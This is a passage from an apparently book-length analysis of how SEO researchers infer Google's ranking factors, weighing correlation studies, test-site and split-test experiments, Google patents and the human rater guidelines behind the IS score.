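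| Authority of the domain | 33% | 10% | 30% |
| Content written by users | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| Page speed | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Visible keywords | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Correlation with Google's order | 0.576 | 0.636 | 0.661 |

The last two fit almost equally well, but domain authority has three times as much weight in one as in the other. The best weighting also changed from month to month. By August, the weight of content written by users had gone from 0% to 40%. Miklosik and colleagues took such changes as evidence that every situation is unique, and advised companies to divide their effort according to the best-fitting weights.

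That is risky advice, because ten results are too few to support it. Miklosik and colleagues treated a correlation above 0.3 for a single feature as significant. With ten pages, an irrelevant feature would have a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 about 40% of the time by chance. Trying many combinations of features and keeping the best makes a high score by chance even more likely. Miklosik and colleagues also chose and judged each weighting on the same ten pages, whereas Su and colleagues tested theirs on new queries.

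Testing a model on new queries doesn't correct for missing inputs. Neither group could measure other people's clicks, and nobody outside Google could measure Q*. If well-linked pages also tend to get more clicks, a model without click data will attribute some of the effect of clicks to links. It may still predict almost as well, because links and clicks are correlated on the new queries too. Two studies missing the same inputs can therefore agree that PageRank dominates and both overstate its weight.

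The Bing experiment is a clear case of one signal standing in for another. Adding Google's PageRank scores significantly improved the predictions of Bing's rankings. Su and colleagues suggested that PageRank approximated some link measure of Bing's own, and sensibly didn't conclude that Bing used Google's scores. The same caution applies to Google, where a heavy weight on toolbar PageRank might reflect PageRank itself, some other link signal, or something merely correlated with links.

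Su and colleagues argued that they had minimized the effect of clicks by choosing queries that lead to rarely visited pages. This is plausible for "dhclient", a Linux command, but less so for "zodiac", "galaxy" or "platinum". The pages less than a day old are better support, because they had had little time to collect clicks or a PageRank score. The model's predictions were best for these pages, as one would expect if the missing inputs caused much of the error on older pages, although the queries also differed.

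Missing inputs also weaken the paper's most striking claim, that Google was biased against blogs. Su and colleagues labelled a page a blog if the word "blog" appeared in its address, title or snippet, and found that adding a penalty for these pages improved the model's predictions. Google ranked one post about the program rsync 32nd, while the model without the penalty would have ranked it 8th. But the penalty would also have improved the model if Google had no rule about blogs and blog posts generally got fewer clicks or lower quality scores. To find bias this way, an auditor needs to measure every legitimate reason for a low ranking, and Su and colleagues could measure only 17 features.

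### The weight on meta descriptions

A meta description is a short summary in a page's code that visitors don't see on the page. Su and colleagues called it one of the dominating factors in Google's algorithm. In September 2009, four months after the team collected its data, Google said that it sometimes displayed these descriptions in search results but didn't use them in ranking.

Google's short denials need careful reading, but this one is specific, and most of the other outside evidence agrees with it. The 2007 panel gave the tag a score of 2.0. Ziakis and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.03, though from only three searches. Semrush found in 2024 that having the exact search term in the description didn't seem to matter. The weight is therefore probably a mistake, at least as a claim about the tag's direct effect on ranking.

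The simplest explanation is that people who put a search term in the description also put it in other places that Google does look at. But the model already includes the title, the address and the headings, so the description would have to be a proxy for something else, such as the general care that went into the page.

Descriptions might also affect rankings indirectly, through clicks. Scottie Claiborne, one of the 2007 panelists, noted that a good description can persuade users to click on a result. If Google then ranks the page higher because of those clicks, improving the description would help even though Google never scores it. Su and colleagues would then be wrong that Google scores descriptions but right, perhaps by accident, that site owners should improve them. Their data can't distinguish this from the first explanation because it includes no clicks or deliberate changes to descriptions.

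### Scoring the method at the four levels

The studies did a decent job of identifying the inputs Google uses. The disclosures confirm that these include PageRank, anchors and the words on the page, all of which had ranked highly in polls or fitted models. But Google's founders had described all three in 1998, so the studies deserve little credit for discovering them. Outsiders can also test only the features they think of and can measure, so they couldn't test Q* and could only offer opinions about clicks. Whether Google uses social shares remains undecided, because none of the inside evidence described so far addresses it.

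None of the claims about weights has been confirmed. The public evidence contains no figures to compare with those Su and colleagues found, so even the claim that PageRank had the largest weight is undecided. Su, Luh and Miklosik reached different answers, which gives some reason to doubt all of them, and Kim's account of curves and thresholds gives another.

The studies don't address the target metric. A model is fitted to match Google's order, whether that order is good or bad. When Google deliberately worsened its results for about three months in 2020, a model trained on them could have predicted the top ten just as well as before. Its weights might have shifted a little, but an SEO couldn't have learned from them that quality had fallen, or that Google was finding out how much revenue it would lose.

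## Experiments with test sites

An SEO can test whether social shares affect ranking by buying a thousand shares for a fifth-ranked page and seeing whether the page moves. If nothing else changes in the meantime, any movement must come from the shares. Comparing existing pages is less reliable because better pages tend to get more shares. Buying shares avoids this problem because the number bought doesn't depend on the page's quality.

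Experiments on search rankings are hard to control because a page's position also depends on competitors, searchers and Google's engineers, all of whom may change what they do during the test. SEOs have tried to address this problem by building new sites that target invented words, altering pages on live sites, and dividing a large site's similar pages into a treated group and a control group.

### A failed attempt to isolate features

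Su and colleagues tried two kinds of test site before turning to fitted models. They copied slashdot.org and coffeegeek.com to a new domain, changing little except the addresses. Because the words on each page stayed the same, any difference in ranking between a copy and its original would have to come from something else, such as PageRank or the domain's reputation. They gave Google a list of every page, but Google indexed very few of them. Su and colleagues thought the crawler was saving resources, or that Google had taken the copied site for spam. If Google did take the site for spam, copying the pages had changed how Google treated them.

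They then created their own pages, with different numbers of keywords in different parts of the code. They planned to record a page's position each time Google indexed it, then rewrite the page and wait for the next measurement. But Google indexed fewer than 20 pages per domain and revisited them about once a week, so each domain provided fewer than 20 measurements a week. Testing the 17 features they later used in their models, at five levels each, would take 85 versions of a page, or more than four weeks on one domain even without repeating any measurements. They gave up after several weeks.

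### Ten sites and two invented words

Most SEOs who build test sites settle for a smaller question, such as whether one feature has any effect at all. Reboot Online, a British SEO and digital PR agency, asked this about outbound links, which lead from a page to other sites. Aharony (2020), in *Study*, describes the experiment:

1. The agency invented a beauty compound called Phylandocic, a word that returned no results on Google.
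2. It registered ten new domains with meaningless names and put a similar 300-word article about the compound on each one.
3. Five of the articles linked to Oxford University, Cambridge University and the Genome Research Institute. The other five named authoritative sources in plain text.
4. It released the sites one at a time, alternating between the two groups, and waited for Google to index each site before releasing the next.
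5. It recorded the rankings every day for five months, until February 21, 2016.

The articles also contained a second invented word, Ancludixis, which was never part of a link. If links helped only the words inside them, the sites with outbound links would rank higher for Phylandocic but not for Ancludixis. Aharony reported a benefit for both words, apart from turbulence in November and January, and concluded that outbound links to authoritative sites help a page rank.

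Clicks are unlikely to explain the rankings, because only two people at the agency knew the words and domains, and they avoided clicking on the results. But the ten sites hardly changed from one day to the next, so five months of daily rankings amount to far fewer than 150 separate tests.

Suppose links make no difference and Google puts the ten sites in random order. The linked sites will take all five top places about once in 252 tries, so that result from a single planned test would be fairly strong evidence that links matter. They will take at least four of the top five places about 10% of the time. If 20 agencies ran this test on a feature that Google ignores, the chance that at least one would see four or more of its test sites in the top five is 89%. An agency with a striking result also has more reason to publish than one without.

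Reboot also had a commercial reason to want this answer. Aharony complained that site owners were reluctant to link to the content the agency promoted. The agency says it repeated the experiment with new domains in April 2020 and got the same results, but it only added a short note to the original article, without data. Aharony says a Dutch SEO reported similar results. These repeats make a fluke less likely, but nobody can tell how much less without the rankings.

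Less than a month before Reboot published its results, John Mueller said that outbound links are not a ranking factor, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Study Says Outbound Links Helps Google Rankings, Despite What Google Says* (2016). Rand Fishkin, who looked at Reboot's data before publication, thought linking to good sites was "almost certainly a net benefit". None of the disclosures described so far settles the dispute.

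Even if Reboot's result is real, it may not apply to an established site. A new domain with a meaningless name, no incoming links and an article about a nonexistent compound looks a lot like spam. Links to two famous universities might make it look slightly less like spam. A newspaper that already links to thousands of sites would gain nothing from adding them.

Using an invented word also limits what the test can show. Reboot's sites had no incoming links and almost no clicks, so of the three topicality signals Kim named, only the words on the page applied. The articles were also nearly identical, so even a tiny signal could decide their order. The same signal might never move a page past a real competitor. Aharony acknowledged that the experiment didn't show how powerful outbound links are.

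### Kyle Roof's tests and the Latin page

Kyle Roof, an SEO who sells a tool for adjusting the words on a page, has run more than 400 tests using words that return no search results. In Bigeye's podcast interview *The Science of SEO with Kyle Roof*, he describes publishing several identical pages, waiting for Google to index them, and changing the one ranked in the middle. The change is a positive factor if the page rises, a negative factor if it falls, and ignored by Google if the page stays put. Roof then runs the test in reverse by making the change on all the other pages, which should push the middle page down if the change helps.

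The reverse test is a sensible check, but it adds less if identical pages often swap places anyway. In the worst case, Google orders the five pages at random. The middle page would then rise 40% of the time after a useless change and fall 40% of the time in the reverse test, so about one useless change in six (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%) would look like a positive factor in both tests. Real rankings are probably steadier, and Roof also repeats tests. An SEO could check how steady the rankings are by leaving all five pages alone for a few weeks and counting how often the middle one moves.

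Roof is better known for a 2018 contest in which 27 professionals had 30 days to get a new domain to rank for "rhinoplasty Plano", a search for nose surgery in a Texas city. Roof's team filled its site with lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. The team worked out how often the search term and related words should appear, and pasted them into the text. The site finished fifth in the contest, on the ninth page of search results. By Roof's account, it reached the first page about two weeks later and first place two weeks after that.

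Roof concluded that the other words on a page "don't really matter too much". The contest can't support that conclusion, because it had no matching site with the same keywords in readable English. The Latin site also had other advantages. Its address, rhinoplastyplano.co, matched the search term exactly. Search Engine Journal's *SEO Contest Exposes Weakness in Google’s Algorithm*, which showed the site in second place, reported that it had numerous local business listings and markup for customer reviews. Search Engine Journal suspected that the listings had helped the site rank, and warned readers not to assume that the most visible tactics had caused the ranking.

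The page does disprove the strong claim that Google won't rank a page highly unless people can read it. One counterexample is enough for that, even without a control.

Roof said Google removed the site about six hours after an online publication wrote about it. That night, in about 12 minutes, Google also removed 20 of his test sites unrelated to the contest. Roof thought this "completely validated" the method, since Google would have ignored someone who was merely lucky. But Google had a good reason to remove a gibberish page from medical results however it got there, and test pages made for search engines might also break its spam rules. If Roof's account is accurate, the removals show that Google could connect one person's test sites and end all the experiments at once.

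Roof also said that Google responded with a new rule against text that makes no sense to readers but contains keywords. The surviving copies of the rules are consistent with this. The examples in Search Engine Roundtable's *Machine Generated Content For Human Consumption Against Google's Guidelines?* (2017) don't include such a line, but the later list in Ahrefs' *Auto-Generated Content* does. The copies don't show exactly when Google added the line, or why.

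### From one altered page to a split test

Tests on live sites avoid the artificial conditions of tests that use an invented word. In the simplest version, an SEO records a page's position or traffic, changes its title, waits for Google to crawl the page again, and compares the new figures with the old ones. But the difference also includes the effects of anything else that changed the figures in those weeks, such as a holiday, a competitor's redesign or a Google update.

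A split test deals with this by adding a control group. In Bradford (2020), in *What is SEO A/B testing?*, the testing company SearchPilot sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a large group of pages with the same template, such as the product pages of a shop.
2. Write down what the change should do and why.
3. Divide the pages into two groups with similar traffic that has tended to rise and fall together.
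4. Make the change on one group only. Google and human visitors see the same version of any given page.
5. Use about 100 days of past traffic to forecast what each group would have received without the change, and compare the forecasts with what happens.

Suppose the control pages go from 10,000 visits a week to 11,000, while the treated pages go from 9,000 to 10,400. A before-and-after comparison of the treated pages would suggest that the change raised traffic by 16%. But the control pages grew by 10% without the change, so the treated pages would probably have reached 9,900 without it too, and the change added only about 5%.

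The result of a test can depend heavily on how the pages are divided. Bradford gives the example of a pet shop that happens to put all its cat products in the treated group and starts the test on International Cat Day. Traffic to the treated pages jumps, and the change looks like a success. If each group had half the cat products, traffic to both would rise.

Few sites are large enough for split tests. SearchPilot usually wants hundreds of pages on one template and at least 30,000 visits a month from search. *A Year of SEO Testing with SearchPilot* (Allen, 2019) reports a talk by Dominic Woodman, who ran over 50 split tests in a year. Woodman's first test seemed to succeed, but the site had only 60 search visits a day and the forecasting model didn't fit the past traffic, so Woodman left the test out of the count.

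SearchPilot measures traffic rather than rankings, partly because no tracking tool covers all the rare queries that bring people to a large site. This suits site owners, who want visitors, but it is a drawback for anyone trying to learn how Google ranks pages, because a new title can attract more clicks without changing the page's ranking.

### What the split tests found

Woodman's tests of page titles reduced traffic in 56% of cases, increased it in 6%, and had no detectable effect in the other 38%. Allen doesn't give the number of title tests, but the smallest number that fits these percentages is 16, with nine losses and one gain, so the 6% may be a single test.

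Woodman pointed out that the clients already cared about SEO. Their titles were probably good to begin with, and a change to a good title is more likely to make it worse. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a neglected site.

The other tests had more varied results:

| Change | Effect on search traffic |
|---|---|
| Removing a synonym from titles on car-listing sites | −27% in one region, −20% in another |
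| Making products visible when JavaScript is off | +6%, and +5% in a similar test |
| Adding code that describes the products on category pages | +11% in two countries for one retailer, no gain for three others |
| Adding text to the bottom of category pages | None detected on one site, +3% on another |
| Adding text descriptions to images | None detected |
| Updating the date in a page's code every day without updating the page | +8% |

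Woodman admitted being lucky with the product code. If the three retailers that gained nothing had come first, Woodman would have advised the fourth against it. Will Critchlow, SearchPilot's founder, drew a similar lesson from many more tests. *When SEO Best Practices Backfire* (Critchlow, 2026) reports that, in the company's experience, the kinds of change likely to matter carry over from site to site, but the direction of the effect often doesn't. Changes to page titles, for instance, have produced some of the largest gains and some of the largest losses.

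Google's S-shaped curves could explain why a change helps one site and does nothing for another. But if each signal pushes in only one direction, as Nayak said, the curves can't explain why a change helps one site and hurts another. A more likely reason is then a trade-off between signals or a difference in how people respond to the new result. In one SearchPilot test, traffic fell after a client fixed broken code for breadcrumbs, the trail of category names that can appear with a search result. Critchlow thought the corrected result may have been less tempting to click.

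A test with no detectable effect is also easy to misread. If the margin of error is plus or minus 5%, a real gain of 3% will usually go undetected. In *We're doing business, not science*, Critchlow (2021) told SearchPilot's consultants to call such tests "inconclusive" instead of "null", and often to recommend the change anyway if it was cheap and had a good rationale. Lukas Vermeer, who ran experiments at Booking.com, gave Critchlow a stricter version of this advice: "deploy if you like, but don't claim you have learned something".

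The share of inconclusive tests also depends on the statistical method. SearchPilot replaced its forecasting model in 2019 because the old one produced wider margins of error and more inconclusive results. The 38% for titles therefore reflects the company's tools as well as Google's behavior.

Tests can also show effects that aren't real. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one useless change in 20 will appear to have an effect, and more will if testers stop as soon as a result looks good. Jason Cohen cites a study of more than 2,100 website tests, not SEO tests, in which 40% of the positive results were false. Woodman would wait another ten days to two weeks after an effect appeared. The 11% gain from product code was around 20% at first.

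SearchPilot's business depends on persuading companies to test SEO advice before trusting it, so its choice of published cases deserves some suspicion. One of its findings, reported by Critchlow (2018) in *Marginal losses*, is that experienced SEOs "can be no better than a coin flip" at picking which of two pages will rank higher. The finding came from classroom exercises, and Critchlow doesn't say how many people took part.

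Publishing the plan before the results would remove some of this suspicion, and at least one SEO practitioner has started to do so. In *Selective Link Priority*, Shepard (2026) set out the hypotheses for a repeat of a small 2023 experiment before collecting any data. The experiment tests which link text Google keeps when a page links to the same destination several times. Shepard also built a separate page to check that Google's Search Console can report a known link. Without that check, a link missing from the report could mean either that Google ignored it or that the tool didn't show it.

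### A patent for misleading experimenters

All these designs assume that Google responds to a change in the same way whether or not someone is watching for the response. In 2012 Google received a patent on a system designed to violate this assumption.

Normally, a change that improves a page's score moves the page straight to its new position. Under the patent, Google could first move it through a series of temporary positions, even though nobody has changed the page again. Search Engine Roundtable lists delayed, negative, random and unexpected responses as the four temporary kinds. Google wrote that the method "provides confusing indications of the impact on rank", as quoted in the German magazine Website Boosting.

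Suppose a spammer stuffs keywords into a page in 40th place, and the change would normally lift it to 25th. Google drops it to 55th instead. The spammer, perhaps with an angry client on the phone, takes the keywords out again, and the page ends up no better off than before. If Google delays the rise instead, the spammer may add even more keywords. Bill Slawski, who wrote about search patents for many years, explained both reactions in *Will Google Use Social Engineering to Fight Search Engine Spam?*

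Google can then learn from the reaction. The claims in the patent *Ranking documents* cover comparing a page's later changes with its temporary positions, labelling the page as spam on that basis and lowering its rank. An owner who rewrote a page for its readers has less reason to change it again when its rank drops. But an honest SEO running a careful experiment might well undo the change to see whether the page recovers, and would then behave much like a spammer.

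It is not known whether Google has ever used this system. Companies patent many things they never build, and none of the inside evidence described so far shows the system in operation. Some site owners have blamed it when their pages moved up and down by hundreds of places, but ordinary updates and recrawling can also make rankings erratic.

Woodman's results are some evidence against widespread use of the patented method, at least on large, reputable sites. Changes to titles and descriptions usually affected traffic within two to four days, and several other changes produced gains that lasted for weeks. But the patent targets suspected spam, so a search engine might treat a new domain full of invented words differently from a well-known retailer's site.

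If Google does use it, Roof's method would be the most exposed, because it involves changing a page and watching where the page moves next. Reboot left its links in place from the start and watched for five months, which would give any temporary response time to end. In a split test, random movements would mostly cancel out across hundreds of pages, but a delay or a temporary drop would affect all the treated pages together. Woodman found it hard to reach a conclusion after about four weeks because the margins of error kept growing, so a longer delay could make a test inconclusive even if the change had produced a real gain.

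Even without deliberate deception, four weeks is too short for some of what Google measures, such as its largely static quality score. Woodman acknowledged that split tests can't detect the jump that sometimes occurs after Google reassesses a whole site. The jump would also lift the control pages, since they belong to the same site.

### How far the experiments got

Experiments are better than correlation studies for showing that an input affects rankings, but their most interesting claims are still unsettled. The disclosures described so far confirm that Google uses the words on a page, which nobody doubted, but they don't address outbound links. Test sites can also only test signals that a new page can have, so they reveal little about the effects of clicks or a site's long-term reputation, although Fishkin and others have tried experiments on clicks with real searches.

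Nobody has recovered a weight this way. A split test measures how one change affected traffic on one site, and that effect depends on the weight, the shape of the curve, the site's place on it and the behavior of searchers. The effect may be more useful to the site's owner than the weight. An SEO with enough pages could get closer to the curve by dividing them into five or six groups and applying the same change to a different degree in each, though traffic alone still wouldn't separate changes in ranking from changes in how often searchers click.

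Experiments reveal something about the target metric that a model fitted to Google's order can't. A rater would hardly have graded the Latin page as a good answer for someone considering surgery, yet it ranked near the top. That is direct evidence of a gap between what the ranking rewarded and what its engineers wanted. The falsely updated dates are weaker evidence, because searchers can see dates in the results and may have been fooled along with Google, or instead of it.

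The removal of the Latin page is also a small clue to Google's purpose, since a company content with whatever its formula produced would have left the page alone. But Google could have removed it to protect users, avoid embarrassment or discourage imitators, and the experiment doesn't show which.

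## Reading patents and the guidelines for human raters

Google has published a good deal that SEOs would otherwise have to infer from search results. Its patents describe possible ways to rank pages, and some patents go into great detail. Its guidelines for human raters describe the results it wants its ranking to produce. SEOs usually read the patents for signals and weights, but the guidelines come closer to describing the target metric.

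### What a patent discloses

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in exchange the owner has to describe the invention publicly. The description can be long and speculative, but legal protection covers only the claims, which are numbered statements that define the invention.

A Google patent is good evidence that someone at the company had thought of a method by a certain date and that Google considered it worth protecting, but poor evidence that Google uses it. Monahan (2026), in *Digital Sleuthing*, notes that Google often files "defensive patents" on ideas it may never use, to keep others from claiming them. A new patent can also describe an old idea, because it may be published years after Google first claimed the idea (the priority date).

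Bill Slawski, who wrote the blog SEO by the Sea and died in 2022, was the best-known reader of search patents. In *What's the latest SEO misconception* (May 2013), Cutts warned SEOs that a patent with a Google employee's name on it doesn't mean Google is using the method. Several people told Slawski that the warning seemed aimed at him. In his reply, *Avoiding Misinformation from Search Related Patents*, Slawski mostly agreed with Cutts and advised readers neither to take a patent "as gospel" nor to ignore it.

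Slawski compared old patent filings with what Google later did. In 2005 he wrote about a patent application for predicting queries, which raised the possibility of showing results before a user finished typing. Google launched such a feature five years later. Slawski also looked for continuation patents, which add new claims to an old description, because a company that keeps filing them probably still sees some value in the idea. He treated patents as a source of questions for experiments.

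Slawski's most important caveat was that it can be almost impossible to tell whether Google uses a ranking method that leaves no visible trace. People outside Google could see that results now appeared during typing, but they could not confirm a new way of weighting links. His successes with visible features are therefore weak evidence of how often Google used the ranking methods he described, which SEOs cared about most.

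### Links of unequal value

In the 1998 version of PageRank, a page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. In 2004 Google applied for a patent, granted in May 2010, on a model in which a "reasonable surfer" is more likely to click some links than others. Under this model, a link in the main text might pass on more of the page's score than a link to the terms of service.

Under the patent, Google would combine data on which links people click with features of each link, such as its font size, position and wording. From these it would estimate the probability that a user clicks a given link and use that probability as the link's weight.

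The earlier example with three pages shows how much this could matter. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Suppose A's link to B is in small print at the bottom of the page and gets 10% of the clicks, while its link to C gets 90%:

| Page | PageRank with equal links | PageRank with a reasonable surfer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| C | 1.19 | 1.40 |

B loses more than half its score, although the same pages still link to one another.

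Slawski explained the patent on the day Google received it, in *PagRank and the Reasonable Surfer Model* (2010). His one rule of thumb was that the links people are most likely to click probably carry the most weight. He described the patent's lists of features as possible examples, not definitive guidelines. Others soon turned the patent into practical advice. Search Engine Land's *SEO Implications Of Google’s “Reasonable Surfer” Patent* (2010) suggested that a link visible without scrolling should get more weight than one further down.

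The Google documentation leak made it possible to check some of this. In its record of a single link, Google has places for several of the features in the patent:

| Feature in the patent | Leaked attribute | Google's description |
|---|---|---|
| Font size | fontsize | None |
| Position on the page | offset | Distance from the start of the document, needed to recover the order of links |
| Nearby words | context2 | A hash (a short numerical code) of terms near the link |
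| Whether the link stays on the same domain | isLocal | "Roughly" whether both pages are on the same domain |

The record also has an attribute called pagerankWeight, described as a "weight to be stored in linkmaps for pageranker". That fits the patent, but it would also fit the 1998 formula, in which each link on a page with ten links has a weight of one tenth. Font size isn't decisive evidence either, because Google's prototype already recorded the size of words for scoring text.

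Better evidence is a note that Google measures an anchor's quality for ranking by two values, "locality" and "bucket". The belief that Google distinguishes links by more than the PageRank of the pages they come from therefore counts as confirmed, as far as ranking inputs go. But the note could refer mainly to differences between links on different pages, and the record doesn't mention click probability. It is still unclear whether Google ever ran the reasonable surfer model itself.

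Slawski's cautious rule held up better than his later account. In 2016 Google received a continuation patent whose claims put more emphasis on anchor text and the probability of a click. In *Google's Reasonable Surfer Patent Updated*, he wrote that such changes reflect how the patented processes now operate, and that the reasonable surfer had replaced the random one. New claims are weak evidence for either statement, because a company may rewrite its claims to get broader protection or to answer an examiner's objection without changing its software.

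### Paying for a domain years in advance

A Google patent application on scoring pages by their history, published in 2005, caused more excitement. Matt Cutts was one of the inventors. According to one passage, legitimate owners often pay for a domain several years ahead, while spammers rarely use one for more than a year, so Google could use a domain's expiry date as "a factor in predicting the legitimacy of a domain".

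GoDaddy, which sold domains, quoted the passage in its July 2005 newsletter to promote longer registrations, according to a message on a mailing list at SURBL (2005). By the next spring, a hosting company was telling a customer that registering a domain for more than a year would improve the customer's Google rankings. *Registrars & Hosting Companies Using the Google Sandbox* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2006) objected that a spammer who could make millions a month would happily spend a few hundred dollars on a ten-year registration.

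Google's early replies were not clear denials. In 2009 Cutts said that, to the best of his knowledge, no search engine had ever confirmed using the length of a registration, and advised site owners not to worry "very much" about it. John Mueller said the data would be hard to compare because many domain registries don't publish expiry dates. Search Engine Land's *Google Says Domain Registrations Don’t Affect SEO, Or Do They?* pointed out this ambiguity and recalled that Jon Glick, a former member of Yahoo's search team, had said the length was one signal among many. So the idea was not absurd, and it may have been true of another search engine.

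The leaked documentation has a module for domain registration, in which Google stores the date someone last created the domain and the date it "last expired". The module has no field for how many years the owner has paid ahead. Google could keep that figure somewhere else, so the belief is undecided, but it is probably false. Mueller later dismissed the signal as impractical, and Slawski found that none of the application's dozen or more continuation patents listed registration length in its claims.

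The leak fits another part of the same application much better. *Information retrieval based on historical data* (Google Patents, 2005) also covers domains that change subject, perhaps under a new owner. Old links would still lead to such a domain, so the new site could rank for queries it no longer answers. The application proposes estimating when the change happened and discounting or ignoring earlier links.

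Suppose a charity lets its domain expire and a casino buys it. To discount the charity's old links, Google would need to know when the domain expired and when each link to it first appeared. The leaked documentation includes both dates, and Google notes that it counts them from the same starting point, which a "history project" chose. The record of a link also has a flag for expired domains. This data is well suited to discounting the old links, though it doesn't prove that Google does so. SEOs who bought expired domains for their links had more reason to worry about the patent application than honest owners who renewed every year.

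Readers could not have told from the application alone which passage to believe. It covers 13 kinds of historical data, and Google often leaves open whether a signal would help or hurt a page. A sudden burst of new links may mean that a page has become topical, as a health agency's site might during an outbreak, or that its owner is buying links. Google may adjust scores for age "either positively or negatively". Broad wording like this protects more versions of an invention, but it also makes accidental matches easy to find, as with the leaked attributes.

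### LSI keywords

Latent semantic indexing (LSI) is a real method for finding documents by meaning. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues patented it in *Computer information retrieval using latent semantic structure*, filed in 1988, before the web existed and a decade before Google. They wanted a search for one word to find documents that use another word for the same thing.

LSI starts with a table of which words occur in which documents. A technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table into patterns and orders them by how much of the table they account for. LSI keeps the strongest patterns and discards the rest as noise.

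Suppose a collection has three pages. One contains "car" and "engine", another "automobile" and "engine", and the last "flour" and "oven". The strongest pattern is the one that the two motoring pages share, and the next is baking. The weakest is the contrast between saying "car" and saying "automobile". Dropping it changes the table like this:

| Word | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
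| car | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 |
| automobile | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 |
| engine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| flour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oven | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Page 2 now has a value of 0.5 for "car", a word it doesn't contain, so a search for "car" can find it.

In February 2005, Lewis told marketers in *Google Latent Semantic Indexing* that Google had been using LSI for a while and had recently given it more weight. SEOs then looked for "LSI keywords", related words that supposedly help a page rank. Ahrefs' *LSI Keywords* gives "tires" and "automatic transmission" as examples for a page about cars. In 2018, *how to use LSI for SEO* still called the method "extremely important" for websites.

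The advice to add synonyms wouldn't follow even if Google used LSI. A search engine applies LSI to its whole collection so that a page can match a search without containing every synonym. If this works, a site owner has less reason to add "automobile" to a page about cars. LSI also suits collections that change slowly, but the web doesn't change slowly.

Mueller said in 2019 that "there's no such thing as LSI keywords", and repeated the point in 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2023). None of the testimony or leaked material described so far shows Google using LSI, so whether it does is technically undecided, though nothing supports the claim. The broader guess that Google would match pages by meaning was right. RankEmbed does this with lists of numbers, a method distantly related to LSI, but guessing that Google used LSI didn't help predict how RankEmbed would treat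 a particular page.

The belief may have survived because the advice sometimes works for another reason. Adding a paragraph about tires to a page about cars gives the page a chance to appear in searches for tires, and an SEO who sees more visitors afterward could easily credit LSI. Someone with Slawski's habits would have been wary of the patent because it was very old and didn't belong to Google.

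### From raters' grades to the IS score

The guidelines for human raters describe the hidden objective at a different level. Several editions leaked before Google published the full document in November 2015. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023), Pandu Nayak called it "our product spec" and "what search wants to be". He said Google publishes it for transparency and to guide site owners.

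Google has about 16,000 raters around the world. They read the guidelines, which Nayak put at 160 pages, and take a test on them. Google then shows them a sample of queries with results, and they judge how relevant the results are and whether they come from reliable sources. Google combines the grades for each query, then averages over the sample to get the information satisfaction (IS) score, which ranges from 0 to 100.

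Slides from a government expert, the information retrieval researcher Douglas Oard, give part of the arithmetic. In Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, a version of the score called IS4@5 covers the top five positions, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Suppose raters grade each result out of 100 and the score for a query is the weighted average:

| Grades from first to fifth | Score |
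|---|---|
| 90, 60, 60, 30, 30 | 67.2 |
| 60, 90, 60, 30, 30 | 60.7 |
| 90, 60, 30, 60, 30 | 66.1 |

Swapping the first two results lowers a query's score by about 6.6 points, while swapping the third and fourth lowers it by about 1.1. If the first swap happened on one query in 13, the score for the whole sample would fall by half a point, which is what Nayak expected from removing Wikipedia.

The five positions include maps, information panels and other features as well as ordinary links. If a map comes first, the links below it have only 56% of the total weight. So an engineer could improve the ordinary results a lot without changing the score much.

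Google sets yearly goals for IS and for a separate page quality score, which measures reliability. It also uses other tests before making a change. In 2017, when engineers considered cutting the data behind Navboost from 18 months to 13, they showed evaluators the old and new results side by side. They also mixed the two rankings in live searches to see which results users clicked, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Afternoon Session)* (2023).

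The target was therefore largely public for eight years before the trial, while the weights stayed secret. The guidelines don't contain the sample of queries or the full rule for combining grades, but an SEO could read exactly what Google asked its graders to reward. That was far more than anyone outside Google knew about the weight of a link.

### What the score misses

Nayak gave a good reason for relying on raters and not just on clicks. People click on sensational headlines even when the pages are poor. Google had noticed that small improvements in page quality tended to make its live experiments look slightly worse, because users still looked for the clickbait it had demoted.

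Oard collected several admissions from Google's internal documents about the raters' own blind spots. Raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge how popular something is. They also undervalue fresh results, sometimes because they don't know what was happening when someone typed the query. After an attack in Nice, for example, people who searched for "nice pictures" mostly wanted news and photographs of the attack. A rater who saw that query out of context might give top marks to views of the seafront. Google's staff were told in one document that IS "is an approximation of user utility" and that they should treat it that way.

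Oard, testifying against Google, wanted to show that its user data had benefits the score couldn't detect. Google's expert, Edward Fox, had estimated how the score changed when Google retrained six parts of its ranking with less user data. The difference was 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, compared with a gap of 3.9 points between Google and Bing. Fox concluded that user data explained very little of Google's lead. Oard replied that Google had retrained only some of the parts that use such data, and that the score couldn't detect some of the loss.

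Oard also accused Google of "teaching to the test". Engineers tune Navboost's parameters to raise IS ratings, and they train RankBrain and DeepRank partly on those ratings. Bing doesn't train on Google's grades, so part of Google's lead may come from having trained on them. The same problem could arise inside Google. If raters gave slightly too much credit to pages with long lists of references, a model trained on their grades could learn to favor such pages, which would raise the score without helping users.

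Google tested whether the IS score mattered to users by checking whether they searched more when it was higher. Nayak found it remarkable that users noticed changes "subliminally". The public transcript omits the size of the effect. More searching is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, because people who get bad answers may have to search again, though they might eventually give up on Google.

### Expertise and trust as a supposed score

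SEOs often treated E-E-A-T, the qualities raters look for, such as expertise and trustworthiness, as a number that Google computes for each page. They tried to raise it by adding details such as author biographies. This confuses the qualities the ranking is meant to reward with the inputs it uses. A rater can look up the doctor named on a page about chemotherapy and decide whether to trust the advice, but the ranking has to use something a computer can measure on billions of pages.

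Suppose engineers try a signal that counts links from hospitals. If raters grade the new results higher, the engineers may keep it. The signal then helps trustworthy pages rank higher without measuring trust itself, and adding a biography to a page doesn't affect it. If the biography is invented, a rater who checks it might even give the page a lower grade.

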